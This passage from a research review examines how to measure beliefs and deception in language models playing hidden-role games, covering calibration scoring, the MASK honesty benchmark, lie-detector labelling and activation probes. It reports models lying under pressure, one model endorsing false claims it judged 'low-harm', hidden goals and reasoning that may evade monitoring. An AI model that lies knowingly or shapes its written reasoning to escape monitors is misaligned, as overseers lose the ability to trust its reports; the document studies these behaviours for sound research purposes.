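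The breakdown by role also casts doubt on what the labels mean. Villagers have no secret role to hide, yet they labelled 71% of their own statements as deceptive, almost as large a share as the werewolves did. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers counted hedging and cautious omissions as deception. By that standard, a player who says "I'm not sure about Carl" while privately leaning one way has deceived the group, so the labels show what the model calls deceptive, which is much broader than lying.

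The detection figures need a baseline for the same reason. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 52% and a precision of 71–73%, meaning that when listeners called a statement deceptive, the speaker had usually labelled it that way too. The counts listed for each role give slightly better results, with an accuracy of 57% and a precision of 77%. But speakers had labelled 72% of the judged statements as deceptive. A listener who accused people at random would therefore have a precision of 72%, and one who called every statement deceptive would have an accuracy of 72%, well above the players' accuracy. By the same counts, listeners flagged 57% of the statements labelled deceptive and 44% of those labelled honest, so they could only just tell the two apart.

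Agarwal and colleagues also report that suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over a game, while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%. This rise may not mean that the players gradually identified the werewolves, because the paper's table of suspicion at the end of the game shows that villagers suspected the Seer (54%) more than the werewolves (46%). The werewolves won 70 of the 100 games, the villagers won 10, and the other 20 had no winner.

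When a statement is plainly false, a researcher could combine the two methods to tell whether it is a lie, without relying on the model's idea of deception. If Ann falsely says that Carl is Mafia, and her private answer about his role at the same moment is "villager", she is lying by the ordinary definition. If Ben says the same thing and his private answer is "Mafia", he is mistaken. This works only if Ann tells the truth in private.

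## How should a stated belief be scored?

Even if every player answers private questions honestly, a researcher has to turn an answer such as "Ann is Mafia, confidence 65" into a score. The usual methods can give a high score to a player who has noticed nothing.

### Brier score and calibration error

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and what was true:

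Brier score = average of (p − y)².

Here p is the stated probability that a player is Mafia, and y is 1 if the player is Mafia and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Perfect knowledge scores 0, answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and being certain and wrong every time scores 1.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If Ben is well calibrated, about 70% of the people he calls 70% likely to be Mafia really are. To measure *expected calibration error* (ECE), a researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated probability. In each bin, the researcher compares the average stated probability with the share of those players who were Mafia, then averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

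ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |average stated probability − share who were Mafia|.

Suppose Ben gives ten answers over several games. He gives five players an 80% chance of being Mafia, and three of them are. He gives five others a 20% chance, and one of them is. The gap between his stated probability and the actual share of Mafia is 0.2 for the first five and zero for the others, so his calibration error is 0.1. His Brier score is (7 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.22.

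If he had said 40% about all ten, his calibration error would have been zero, because four of the ten are Mafia. But he would not have distinguished the Mafia from the others. His Brier score would have been 0.24, only slightly worse than before.

### The base-rate trap

Suppose the seven players in the example game talk before the first night, while Gus is still alive. Ben has six others to judge, and the rules tell him that two are Mafia. If he says 1/3 about everyone, his Brier score is

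(2 × (1/3 − 1)² + 4 × (1/3 − 0)²) / 6 = 0.222.

In general, giving everyone the base rate q results in a Brier score of q × (1 − q). Some researchers report one minus the Brier score so that higher is better. On that scale Ben gets 0.778, which looks good even though he has only read the rules.

AmongUs-X reports its "detection skill" this way. The table compares its self-play averages with the scores of a crewmate who gives everyone the base rate. Mirakhor does not report these baselines, which come from applying the formula above to each line-up.

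| Line-up | Reported detection skill | Baseline with everyone alive | Baseline after one crewmate dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.778 |
| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.883 | 0.840 | 0.813 |
| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.749 | 0.760 | 0.750 |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.776 | 0.778 | 0.760 |

The models beat the baseline when there was one impostor, but roughly matched it when there were two. The comparison is approximate because the baseline changes during a game. A crewmate's death lowers it, and ejecting one of two impostors raises it again. An exact comparison would need a separate baseline for each meeting.

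Such scores are clearer when reported as the share of the baseline's error that the models removed. When everyone was alive, that share was 31% and 27% in the one-impostor line-ups, and −5% and −1% in the others.

Mirakhor describes detection as "solved" and says detection skill fell only modestly when a second impostor joined, and therefore attributes the crewmates' extra losses to impostors covering for each other. But with four crewmates, the models removed nearly a third of the baseline's error when there was one impostor and none when there were two, so poorer detection may explain some of the losses.

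A player who scores no better than the baseline may still have some insight, because overconfidence can cancel out its effect on the score. Suppose Ben is certain that Ann and Carl are the Mafia and that everybody else is innocent. Only one of them is guilty, but that is still half of his suspects, compared with the third he would get by guessing. His Brier score is nevertheless 2/6 = 0.333, which is worse than the baseline. If he had stated the same suspicions more cautiously, at 50% for Ann and Carl and 25% for the others, he would have scored 0.208 and beaten the baseline.

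### Is AmongUs-X well calibrated?

Mirakhor argues that the crewmates' probabilities can be taken literally, and concludes that "every model is a calibrated Bayesian on this task". In cross-play, the crewmates' calibration error, computed with 15 bins, was 0.009 for stated probabilities and 0.012 for token-probability readouts.

The paper compares these errors with 0.022, which it calls the floor for a constant forecast. That is the error of a player who says 0% about everyone when 2.2% of the people judged are impostors. A player who said 2.2% about everyone would have no calibration error, so a low error doesn't show that a player knows more than the base rate.

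The base rates in the thesis's cross-play table are also puzzling. They range from 2.2% to 6.2%, depending on the model, but under the rules, the base rate for a crewmate judging the living players is always at least 20%, which is one impostor out of five other players.

The totals suggest that extra judgements about players who were not impostors lowered the calibration error in cross-play. In self-play, the open models produced about 60 judgements per game, of which about 17 concerned real impostors. In cross-play between open models, they produced about 660 per game, of which only about 15 concerned real impostors. Each cross-play game therefore included some 600 extra judgements about players who were not impostors. It is unclear where these came from. If the models gave nearly all of them a probability close to zero, the calibration error would have fallen about elevenfold. The self-play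 error for stated probabilities was 0.106, and an eleventh of that is about 0.01, almost exactly the cross-play figure. The Brier scores in the thesis's table also fit this explanation, since they are only 0.012 to 0.033 for cross-play, whereas the text gives an average of about 0.19.

Calibration was much worse in self-play, where the base rates are close to what the rules imply. The error was 0.273 for the readouts, and both methods did worse with two impostors than with one. Mirakhor attributes the poor results to small samples, but the readout figure pools 78,838 predictions, far too many for chance to produce an error of that size. Mirakhor also says that the pooled self-play results lie within 0.02 of perfect calibration in every bin, which cannot be true if the average gap is 0.106 or 0.273.

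AmongUs-X therefore gives no good reason to think that a crewmate who says 70% is right 70% of the time. It also cannot rule out miscalibration as a cause of the differences in detection skill between models. Miscalibration is less of a problem for its deceptive efficacy scores because they subtract one stated probability from another. If a crewmate always overstated suspicion by the same amount, the error would cancel out.

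### Evidence of overconfidence

MafiaScope's results point to overconfidence. In 30 Russian-language games between copies of a DeepSeek model, players on the village's side made 722 guesses about roles with a stated confidence of 80 or more. Their average confidence was 89.6%, but only 61.4% of the guesses were right. Karpov and colleagues found similar gaps in a second set of DeepSeek games, where average confidence was 85.6% and accuracy was 57.7%, and in games between copies of GPT-4o-mini, where the figures were 86.5% and 49.0%.

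Some of these errors may be less serious than they sound. Players guess exact roles, so one who mistakes the Doctor for an ordinary villager is wrong about the role but right about the side. The engine also requests a guess after every message, so a single mistake can be counted many times if the player keeps repeating it. The 722 guesses came from only 22 games. Even so, a gap of 28 percentage points is large, and it appeared in all three batches.

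*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) provides a stronger example. It tested models on Regent Chess, a chess variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's "Regent". The king is the Regent at first. From the fourth turn, a player may secretly transfer the role to any other piece, and may do so again after 15 more moves. Software records every transfer, so the researcher can look up the Regent's true position at any point. On each turn, the model chooses a move and, in the same response, gives probabilities for where the opponent's Regent is. The opponent is a simple program with a fixed strategy.

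In 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures on squares where it had put the chance of finding the Regent above 50%, and it found the Regent once. Across all captures, its Brier score was 0.1445, compared with 0.0203 for spreading the probability evenly over all the opponent's pieces. The even spread did so well partly because captured pieces were rarely the Regent, so any forecast that stays low scores well.

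This model may be unusually overconfident. Joshi notes that it had the worst calibration of 15 models in a separate benchmark of general questions, but argues that the chess result shows a more specific problem, since about 99% of its excess error came from high-confidence captures. That argument is weak, because the Brier score is designed to penalise confident errors much more heavily. A wrong answer at 70% confidence scores 0.49, and one at 10% scores 0.01.

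Other models did better on high-confidence captures, though the samples are small. GPT-5-mini was right in 2 of 14 and Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 4 of 8, which is consistent with good calibration.

The Regent's position may also have been impossible to work out, since even a hand-built tracker with access to the game's internal state did not reliably beat the even spread. That would explain why the model did not find the Regent, but it would not justify the model's confidence. As Joshi argues, a player who cannot know the answer should spread its probability widely.

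### Justified beliefs and lucky ones

In one of Joshi's games, the model gave a 70% chance to the Regent being on one square, 20% to another and none to a third. It then captured a piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece was the Regent. A win rate would count this game as a success, but a score for beliefs would not, because the model had given the Regent's actual square no probability.

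But a score that compares beliefs with the true roles is still partly an outcome measure, because a justified belief can be wrong and a baseless one right. Suppose that during the opening discussion Emil backs an accusation for which nobody has given a reason. Ben knows from earlier games that Mafia members do this 40% of the time and villagers 20%. He started at 1/3, so by Bayes' rule the probability that Emil is Mafia is now

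(1/3 × 0.4) / (1/3 × 0.4 + 2/3 × 0.2) = 1/2.

Emil is in fact a villager, so Ben's answer of 50% gets a penalty of 0.25. Fay, who was not paying attention, says 5% because she likes Emil's name. Her penalty is 0.0025, a hundredth of Ben's.

Over many such cases Ben would come out ahead. If the evidence supports a probability of q and a player says p, the expected Brier score is

q × (1 − q) + (p − q)².

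The first part is the uncertainty that the evidence leaves, which no reasoning can remove. The second part is the penalty for departing from the evidence, which is zero for Ben and (0.05 − 0.5)² = 0.2025 for Fay. That difference would reach twice its standard error after about 20 independent cases, or about 400 if Fay had said 60%. Judgements from the same game are not independent.

The formula also shows why Brier scores from different games are hard to compare. If the Mafia lie perfectly, the best possible belief is still the base rate, so a flawless reasoner scores the same as someone who knows only the rules. A researcher needs to know q to isolate the quality of the reasoning.

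### Working out what the evidence supports

Sometimes the rules of a game are enough to score a stated belief. In the Avalon puzzle from Rahimirad and colleagues, Alice and Bob fail one quest, and Carol and Dave fail another. Only four of the ten possible pairs of Evil players include someone from each quest. These pairs are equally likely, so each of the four players has a 50% chance of being Evil, and Eve has a 0% chance. A researcher can compare a model's answers with these probabilities without knowing who was really Evil.

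Real games also require judgements about behaviour. Rahimirad and colleagues built an Avalon player called GRAIL that forms its beliefs with a *factor graph*, a network that links unknown quantities, here the players' roles, to the rules and evidence that bear on them. One factor enforces the rule that exactly two players are Evil. Each player also has a factor that gives the probability that they are Evil, given the teams, votes and quest results so far. A small neural network, trained on records of more than 100,000 games, supplies these probabilities. A language model then reads the chat and judges whether suspicion of each player should be higher, lower or the same, which moves that player's starting probability above or below 50%.

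GRAIL's beliefs would need some changes to serve as a standard for scoring others. It uses a method called max-product, which looks for the single most likely assignment of roles instead of adding up all the possibilities. Suppose the chance that Alice and Bob are the Evil pair is 40%, and the chances for Carol and Dave and for Carol and Eve are 30% each. Carol is then Evil with a probability of 60% and Alice with 40%. Max-product compares only the most likely pair that includes a player with the most likely pair that doesn't. For Carol that is 30% against 40%, so it gives her 43% and Alice 57%. The method is suitable for finding the most likely assignment, but it ranks these two suspects in the wrong order. With five other players there are only ten possible pairs, so a researcher could easily add up the exact probabilities.

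The harder requirement is knowing how often Evil and Good players do and say particular things. GRAIL's neural network learned these frequencies from game records that contained no conversation. Its beliefs were less certain in games against people than in games against language models, and the chat affected those beliefs more. GRAIL's teams won 67% of 15 games against human opponents, but this doesn't show that its probabilities are accurate.

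The correct belief also depends on who is playing. In Huang and Xiao's Mafia experiment, not claiming to be a citizen was a strong sign of guilt in the opening games, but a much weaker one once most villagers stopped claiming it. A reference belief based on the opening games would soon have penalised players for reasoning correctly.

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* describes a simpler tracker, which updates each player's role probabilities after every logged event. Each update depends on whether the event raises or lowers a probability, how credible its source is, and how much weight that kind of event carries. A researcher can trace every change in belief to these factors. However, the result is a fair standard only if the weights match how players behave.

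Joshi avoids the problem by using an opponent whose code anyone can read, so it is possible to calculate how much of its behaviour is predictable. Once a transfer had happened, the board helped predict where the Regent had gone. A predictor that picked three candidate pieces included the right one 83% of the time, compared with 38% for a naive guess. But the timing of transfers was close to random, so a player could rarely know whether there had been one. The limitation of this approach is that the opponent is much simpler than a person or a language model.

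With any method, the reference belief must be based only on what the player has seen. If the Sheriff has privately learned that Dina is Mafia, a tracker with access to that result would lower Ben's score for not knowing it.

A reference belief could also show whether the models in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* overreacted to accusations from players they trusted. The models would first have to answer in probabilities, because a rise of one point on a scale from −3 to +3 doesn't correspond to a fixed change in probability.

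### Scoring beliefs about beliefs

A second-order belief is usually scored against the other player's own reported belief, as in MafiaScope, because the true roles don't show whether it is right. If Ben predicts that Fay gives him a 60% chance of being Mafia, and Fay's private answer is 30%, his squared error is 0.09. This score can't be more reliable than Fay's answer. It also needs its own baseline, such as predicting the average level of suspicion for everyone.

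MafiaScope's players overpredicted suspicion even more in the 30 Russian-language games. Across 5,301 comparisons, Karpov and colleagues counted 1,105 predictions of suspicion and 420 reports of it, a ratio of 2.63. At least 685 of the predictions were therefore false alarms, so the players' accuracy in predicting whether somebody suspected them was at most 87%. A player who always answered "nobody suspects me" would have been 92% accurate.

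The ratio has the opposite weakness. Ben would get a perfect ratio of 1 if he predicted that Fay suspected him and Carl did not, when the truth was the other way round. A useful score has to compare each prediction with the truth and give credit only for doing better than always giving the same answer.

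## Is the private answer what the model believes?

When a researcher privately asks Ann and Ben about the other players, their answers may not match their beliefs. Ann may keep up her cover story. Ben may never have considered what Fay thinks of him, and may make something up because he was asked. Either might answer differently if the researcher reworded or repeated the question. If they remember the question, it may also change how they play afterwards.

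To check for these problems, the researcher needs some evidence of what a model believes besides the answer itself.

### Three grounds for attributing a belief

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, needed a standard of this kind to label examples for training a lie detector. They wanted to detect *knowing falsehoods*, which are statements that a model makes while believing them to be false. They count a model as believing something if any one of these conditions holds:

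- The model's context (the text it is responding to) contains clear evidence for it.
- The context contains some pressure to deny it, but the model very probably affirms it once the researcher removes the pressure and changes as little else as possible.
- The model does well on training text that it could not have predicted without treating the statement as true. This covers well-known facts, and also goals that researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

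In the example game, Ann's instructions name her partner, so by the first condition she believes that Dina is Mafia and Carl is not, whatever she answers in private. Because the researcher already knows this, asking her about roles is a useful test of whether her private answers are honest. If Ann's copy answers that Dina is a villager, it is still in character, and the researcher should also distrust its other answers, such as who it thinks suspects Ann. A truthful answer about Dina is weaker evidence about the other answers, because the copy could be frank about Dina and guarded about the rest.

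Ben's context contains no clear evidence about who is Mafia, and the model could not have learned this in training, so only the second condition can establish what Ben believes about it. The same is true of Ann's beliefs about what others think of her. The standard is therefore most reliable for beliefs that a researcher could already look up.

The first condition can also credit a model with too much, since a model may fail to use the evidence it has. The smaller DeepSeek-R1 models that failed to solve the Avalon puzzle had all the facts they needed to prove that Eve was Good. Hollinsworth and colleagues have simpler cases in mind, such as a tool result that states the fact outright.

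### Removing the reason to lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses the second condition to measure lying. Each of its 1,500 items concerns a verifiable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, for example by having it write for an audience that its employer wants to mislead. Separately, the researchers ask three neutral questions about the same fact, and for yes-or-no facts they add two related questions. If all the answers agree, the researchers treat them as the model's belief and count a pressured statement that contradicts them as a lie. If the answers disagree, they record "no belief" and do not count the statement as a lie.

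Some items rely on the first condition instead. In about a quarter of them, the prompt supplies the true facts, so the researchers assume the model knows those facts and don't ask neutral questions.

Of ten prominent models at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on the fewest items (26.6%) and Grok 2 on the most (63.0%).

This method is difficult to transfer to a hidden-role game. Ren and colleagues can discard the pressure prompt entirely because the model's belief about the poverty rate does not depend on it. Ann learns that Dina is Mafia from the same instructions that give her a reason to hide it, so deleting them would also delete the belief. A researcher would have to keep the facts and remove only the motive, perhaps by telling a copy of Ann that the game is over and secrecy no longer matters. In MafiaScope, players answer the questions with their original instructions in place, so the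 Mafia members still have a reason to lie. Karpov and colleagues warn that these players' reports "may be strategic".

Ren and colleagues also avoided obvious role-play and fictional settings because they thought these might not trigger genuine deceit. Mafia involves both role-play and fiction, so MASK scores are a poor guide to how honestly a model playing Ann would answer private questions.

### MASK scores since 2025

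Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished items, lists honesty scores from 42% to 96%. The score is the share of items on which the model did not lie. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning on scored 95%, and Mistral Medium 3 scored 43%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of one of Anthropic's reports, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

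Newer models can be less honest than older ones. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model had a lower honesty rate than other Claude models since Mythos Preview. It was more willing to follow system prompts that instructed it to make claims it considered false, including that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids.

In the original MASK paper, models trained with more computing power tended to lie more, with a rank correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty across 27 models. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews results for seven newer models. Most fit the old pattern, but two are much more honest than expected.

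Part of that pattern may come from the scoring. A model's honesty score is the share of items on which it does not lie, including items on which it has no stable belief or answers evasively. Suppose that two models each lie on half of the items about which they have a clear belief and answer the other half truthfully. If one has clear beliefs on 90% of all items and the other on 60%, they score 55% and 70%, although they are equally willing to lie. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so more of their items can be counted as lies.

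### Confessions and written reasoning

Ren and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o would admit to its lies. After each pressured response, they sent a follow-up message meant to remove the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its persona, and asked whether what it had just said was honest. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time, not counting evasive responses. Ren and colleagues note that the model may sometimes have stayed in its persona, as Ann might when a researcher questions her privately.

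One baseline for the 83.6% agreement is a model that always says it lied. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of items, and Scale Labs reports that evasive answers and missing beliefs make up about 25–35% of responses across models. If that holds for GPT-4o, lies were roughly 60–70% of the remaining cases, and such a model would have agreed with the labels that often. But some of the disagreements may be errors in the benchmark's automatic labels, which matched hand-made labels on only 86.4% of a sample of 150 examples.

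A model can also confess without any insight into how it produced the lie. GPT-4o could reread its previous response, notice that it was false and say so, as any well-informed reader could.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can compare that reasoning with a belief report too. On the MASK items where Mythos 5.1 went along with a false claim, it identified the claim as false in its reasoning and justified the response as "low-harm". The reasoning matches the neutral answers in these cases, and the two together are better evidence of a belief than either alone.

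Researchers cannot count on a model's reasoning to be this frank. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to several incidents in which developers accidentally put pressure on a model's written reasoning during training. Such pressure could teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable instead of reflecting how it reached its answer.

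Anthropic also rates its models for "unfaithful thinking". Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The rating depends on whether the reasoning would surprise somebody who had seen only the model's output. A model that gave the same false account in its reasoning and its output would therefore do well.

A self-report can be consistent without being true. Mythos 5.1 rated its own sentiment very consistently in repeated interviews about its circumstances, but the concern it expressed most often was that its self-reports might not be valid, because it might answer positively only as a result of training. Training could also teach a model to give the same private answer about a game every time, regardless of what it had inferred from the conversation.

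These tests from 2025 and 2026 compare one piece of text with another. None compares a self-report with the computation that produced it, so they do not show whether a model's explanation describes its actual reasons. Text alone is sometimes not enough even to identify a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one of the denials is true, and the researchers know which one only from how each model was trained.

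### Asking the same question again

Karpov and colleagues tested how stable MafiaScope's answers are by returning to nine saved moments from five games. At each moment they asked for a ranking of suspects five times, then compared the top suspects in each of the ten possible pairs of answers. The top suspects differed in 42 of the 90 pairs.

| Phase of the game | Saved moments | Pairs that disagreed |
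|---|---|---|
| Introductions | 4 | 30 of 40 |
| Night | 2 | 12 of 20 |
| Discussion | 1 | 0 of 10 |
| Voting | 2 | 0 of 20 |

The number of disagreements during introductions is close to what random guessing would produce. If a player picks one of the six others at random each time, two picks will differ five times in six, or in about 33 pairs out of 40. The players had almost no evidence at that point, but they had to rank everyone anyway. When asked about roles instead, players on the village's side in 30 Russian-language games answered "Unknown" 91.6% of the time in the opening round. The early rankings therefore seem to be suspicions that the players came up with only because they were asked.

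The disagreements at night are more worrying because both night moments came from the second round, when the players already had evidence from a day of discussion and a vote.

The perfect agreement during discussion and voting is encouraging, but it comes from only three moments. If half of all such moments produced unstable answers, a sample of three would contain only stable answers one time in eight.

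Even if a model gives the same answer all five times it reads an argument, it may have reached that conclusion only because it was asked. Ben's answer would then show that the model *can* work out who is suspicious, which is worth knowing in a test of theory of mind, but not that this conclusion was the reason for his vote.

Changing the question can matter as much as repeating it. In the game where the village voted out Gray, Bailey, a player who was not Mafia, came to rank Gray as the most suspicious player. At the same moment, Bailey answered the question about roles by saying that Gray was a Villager, with a confidence of 75. Bailey later voted for Gray, which matched the private belief suggested by the ranking but contradicted the one given in the role report.

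MASK's consistency rule would catch many of these cases. Three random picks from six players all match only one time in 36, so nearly all of the early rankings would count as "no belief". Bailey's two answers would probably fail the check against related questions. If MafiaScope adopted such a rule, it would need to report how many answers were removed, because it is an important finding that a player has no stable view of the others.

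### Does asking change the game?

Karpov and colleagues ran 120 games with private questions and 120 without, mixing the two kinds together and using the same model, prompts and settings. The Mafia won 84 of the games with questions and 89 of those without. This difference of 4.2 percentage points could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 15.3 points fewer Mafia wins with questions to 7.1 points more. Games in both groups had a median of three rounds and 18 messages, not counting votes.

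This result is expected because the model playing Ben in MafiaScope never sees the questions or answers, so it cannot react to them. The comparison mainly tests whether the software keeps them out of the game. Karpov and colleagues also searched 113,794 messages from 471 saved games for traces of the private questions and found none. Neither check can show whether questions are harmless when players remember them. In WOLF, for example, each private suspicion score affects a player's later decisions.

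The same isolation makes the answers harder to interpret. When Ben has to vote, the model reads his conversation followed by an instruction to vote, while the copy reads it followed by a question about roles. A language model processes text in order, so anything it infers while reading the shared conversation is available in both cases. But anything the copy infers in response to the question is available only to the copy. While answering, for example, the copy might infer from how quickly Dina agreed with Ann that the two are partners, an inference the model may never make when voting as Ben.

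### Asking people

Economists also ask players about their beliefs, usually about what an opponent will do next. They cannot question a copy of a player, but they can pay players for accurate answers.

One way to encourage truthful answers is to base the payment on the Brier score. Suppose a person, Ben, thinks there is a 40% chance that Ann is Mafia, and he earns $10 × (1 − Brier score) for his answer. He can expect to earn $7.60 if he says 40% but only $6.70 if he says 10%, so it pays to be truthful. But a cautious person may prefer to say 50%, which earns $7.50 whatever Ann's role is, while saying 40% earns $6.40 if she is Mafia and $8.40 if she isn't.

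The *binarized scoring rule* is meant to fix this by rewarding people with a chance of winning a fixed prize. Saying 40% then gives Ben a 76% chance of the prize and saying 50% gives him 75%, so even a cautious person should tell the truth. In practice, the rule can lead people to misreport. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation*, tested it on questions where participants knew the true probability, so any other answer was an error. When participants had clear information about the incentives, error rates exceeded 40%.

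Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) found that complicated payment methods do not systematically outperform asking people for their beliefs without paying them. In a more recent online comparison, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon also found that methods designed to reward honesty do not always yield better data.

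This is mildly reassuring for research on language models, which do not earn money for their answers. A promise of payment in a prompt is only more text and might change the answer for reasons unrelated to honesty. However, the findings apply better to Ben than to Ann. A person who has no reason to hide a belief may report it accurately without payment, but a player with a secret role may not.

In *Belief Elicitation in the Laboratory*, Schotter and Trevino (2014) reviewed the experiments and concluded that people generally act on the beliefs they report, and that asking for those beliefs during a game seems "not to be too intrusive". In repeated games of matching pennies, however, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, asking for forecasts has changed how people play. The effect appeared only in the early rounds, and only among players whose possible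 payoffs were very unequal. One explanation is that forecasting makes people think more deliberately about their opponent.

Researchers could test for the same effect in language models by adding a third group of MafiaScope games, in which the private questions and answers stay in each player's own history. If the villagers then won more often, the questions might have led them to conclusions they would not otherwise have reached. But any extra text might also affect their play, so a further group should answer equally long questions about something irrelevant. The test would need many more games than Karpov and colleagues ran. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the Mafia's win rate from 74% to 64%, each group would need about 330 games.

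## Can a model's picture of other minds be read from its activations?

The checks on private answers compare one piece of a model's text with another. For models whose inner workings are public, researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes before it writes. Those numbers may contain information about which players suspect Ann, even if the model playing her stays in character whenever a researcher questions it.

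### How an activation probe works

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each layer also includes several *attention heads*, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each head outputs 128 numbers per token.

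A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The x's are the activations, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant. The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a head outputs only two numbers, 0.5 and −1, and the probe has weights of 2 and −1, with b = −0.5. The total is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.82. A probe for "Ann is Mafia" would give that statement a probability of 82%.

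To find the weights, a researcher collects examples with known answers, called labels, and has a computer adjust the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The researcher then tests the probe on held-out examples, which were not used in training. This test is essential because a probe with 128 weights can fit almost any labels, even random ones, on 100 examples.

When a researcher tests many probes, some can also score well by chance. If none of Mistral's 1,024 heads carried any information about a belief, and the researcher tested a probe on each head with 40 held-out yes-or-no examples, about one probe would still get 30 or more right. The researcher should therefore choose the best head with one set of examples and measure its accuracy with another.

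### Noor and the oat milk

Zhu and colleagues trained probes of this kind on false-belief stories. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" to the end of each version, gave the text to Mistral-7B, and recorded each attention head's output at the last token. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it.

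The best head for truth classified 97.8% of held-out examples correctly, and many others were nearly as accurate. For Noor's belief, most heads did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the best reached 78.3%.

The first result is less impressive than it looks because the coworker swaps the milk in both versions, so the statement about almond milk is always true. A probe could predict the truth just by detecting whether the statement matches the latest change in the story.

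Noor's belief is harder to predict because it depends on a combination of two facts, whether the statement is true and whether she saw the swap. She believes a true statement if she saw the swap, and a false one if she did not. If a head represented these two facts separately, a weighted sum of them could get at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. The best head scored only slightly higher, and its published confidence interval of 77.4% to 79.2% understates the uncertainty because it comes from splitting the same stories in 100 different ways. However, the head was about equally accurate on both versions of the stories (81% and 76%). A weighted sum that got three of the four cases right would score 100% on one version and 50% on the other, so the model had probably combined the two facts to some extent.

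To test whether the models use this information, Zhu and colleagues altered the activations of Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B while the models answered questions about the characters' beliefs. They picked the heads with the most accurate probes and added a multiple of each probe's weights to the head's output, which pushes the activations in the direction the probe associates with a particular answer. They also trained a probe to distinguish all four combinations of truth and belief, and used it to find a direction for "the character believes this and it is false". The table shows how often the models answered correctly. "Both" is the share of stories for which a model got both versions right.

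| Direction of the push | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 95% | 31% | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| Random | 33% | 97% | 32% | 49% | 72% | 40% |
| The character believes it | 30% | 96% | 29% | 50% | 73% | 42% |
| It is false | 49% | 84% | 41% | 46% | 65% | 44% |
| The character believes it and it is false | 66% | 85% | 58% | 74% | 63% | 38% |

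Pushing towards "the character believes it" did not improve Mistral's scores, although a probe could partly predict the character's belief from the same heads. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the stronger signal about what is true may have drowned out the signal about what the character believes. The combined direction doubled Mistral's score on false beliefs, and the rise in the "both" column, from 31% to 58%, suggests a real improvement. DeepSeek's score on false beliefs rose by 27 points, but its score on true beliefs fell by 10 and the "both" column barely changed. The push may only have made DeepSeek answer more often that characters hold outdated beliefs, without making it better at telling who had seen what.

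Pushing along the combined direction also raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions in ToMi, a benchmark with quite different stories, from 63.8% to 71.0%. Mistral's score on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so the push did not disrupt the model as a whole.

### Models that watch video

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that process video as well as text. Their dataset, GridToM, pairs 1,296 short animations with written descriptions. Two characters move between three rooms, and one who closes a door can no longer see what happens on the other side. The researchers trained probes on the attention heads of two small models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL. In LLaVA-Next-Video, they found many heads, from the middle layers to the last, that distinguished examples labelled correct from those labelled incorrect.

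These labels make the result hard to interpret. An example counted as incorrect if it stated the wrong belief or if it presented events from the wrong point of view. A probe could therefore classify some examples correctly by detecting which point of view the model had been given, even if the model had inferred nothing about the character's beliefs.

The improvements from altering the activations are also smaller than they appear. With video and text together, LLaVA-Next-Video got both versions of a story right 0.8% of the time, because it tended to give the same answer to both. Altering its activations raised this to 22.0%, still below the 25% expected from random guessing between the two options.

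For Qwen2-VL, Li and colleagues report that accuracy on true beliefs rose by 33.8 points, from 26.6% to 60.4%, while accuracy on false beliefs was 97.4%. A model with those scores must get both versions right at least 57.8% of the time, but they report 31.2%. The numbers fit together exactly if 33.8% was the new accuracy on true beliefs rather than the gain, in which case the gain was about 7 points.

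### Decoding is not use

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about a belief. The model may still not use that information, or the probe may have computed the belief from simpler information. For example, if the activations recorded only the words of Noor's story, a sufficiently complex probe could solve the false-belief task itself. This is one reason researchers prefer linear probes, which can compute much less.

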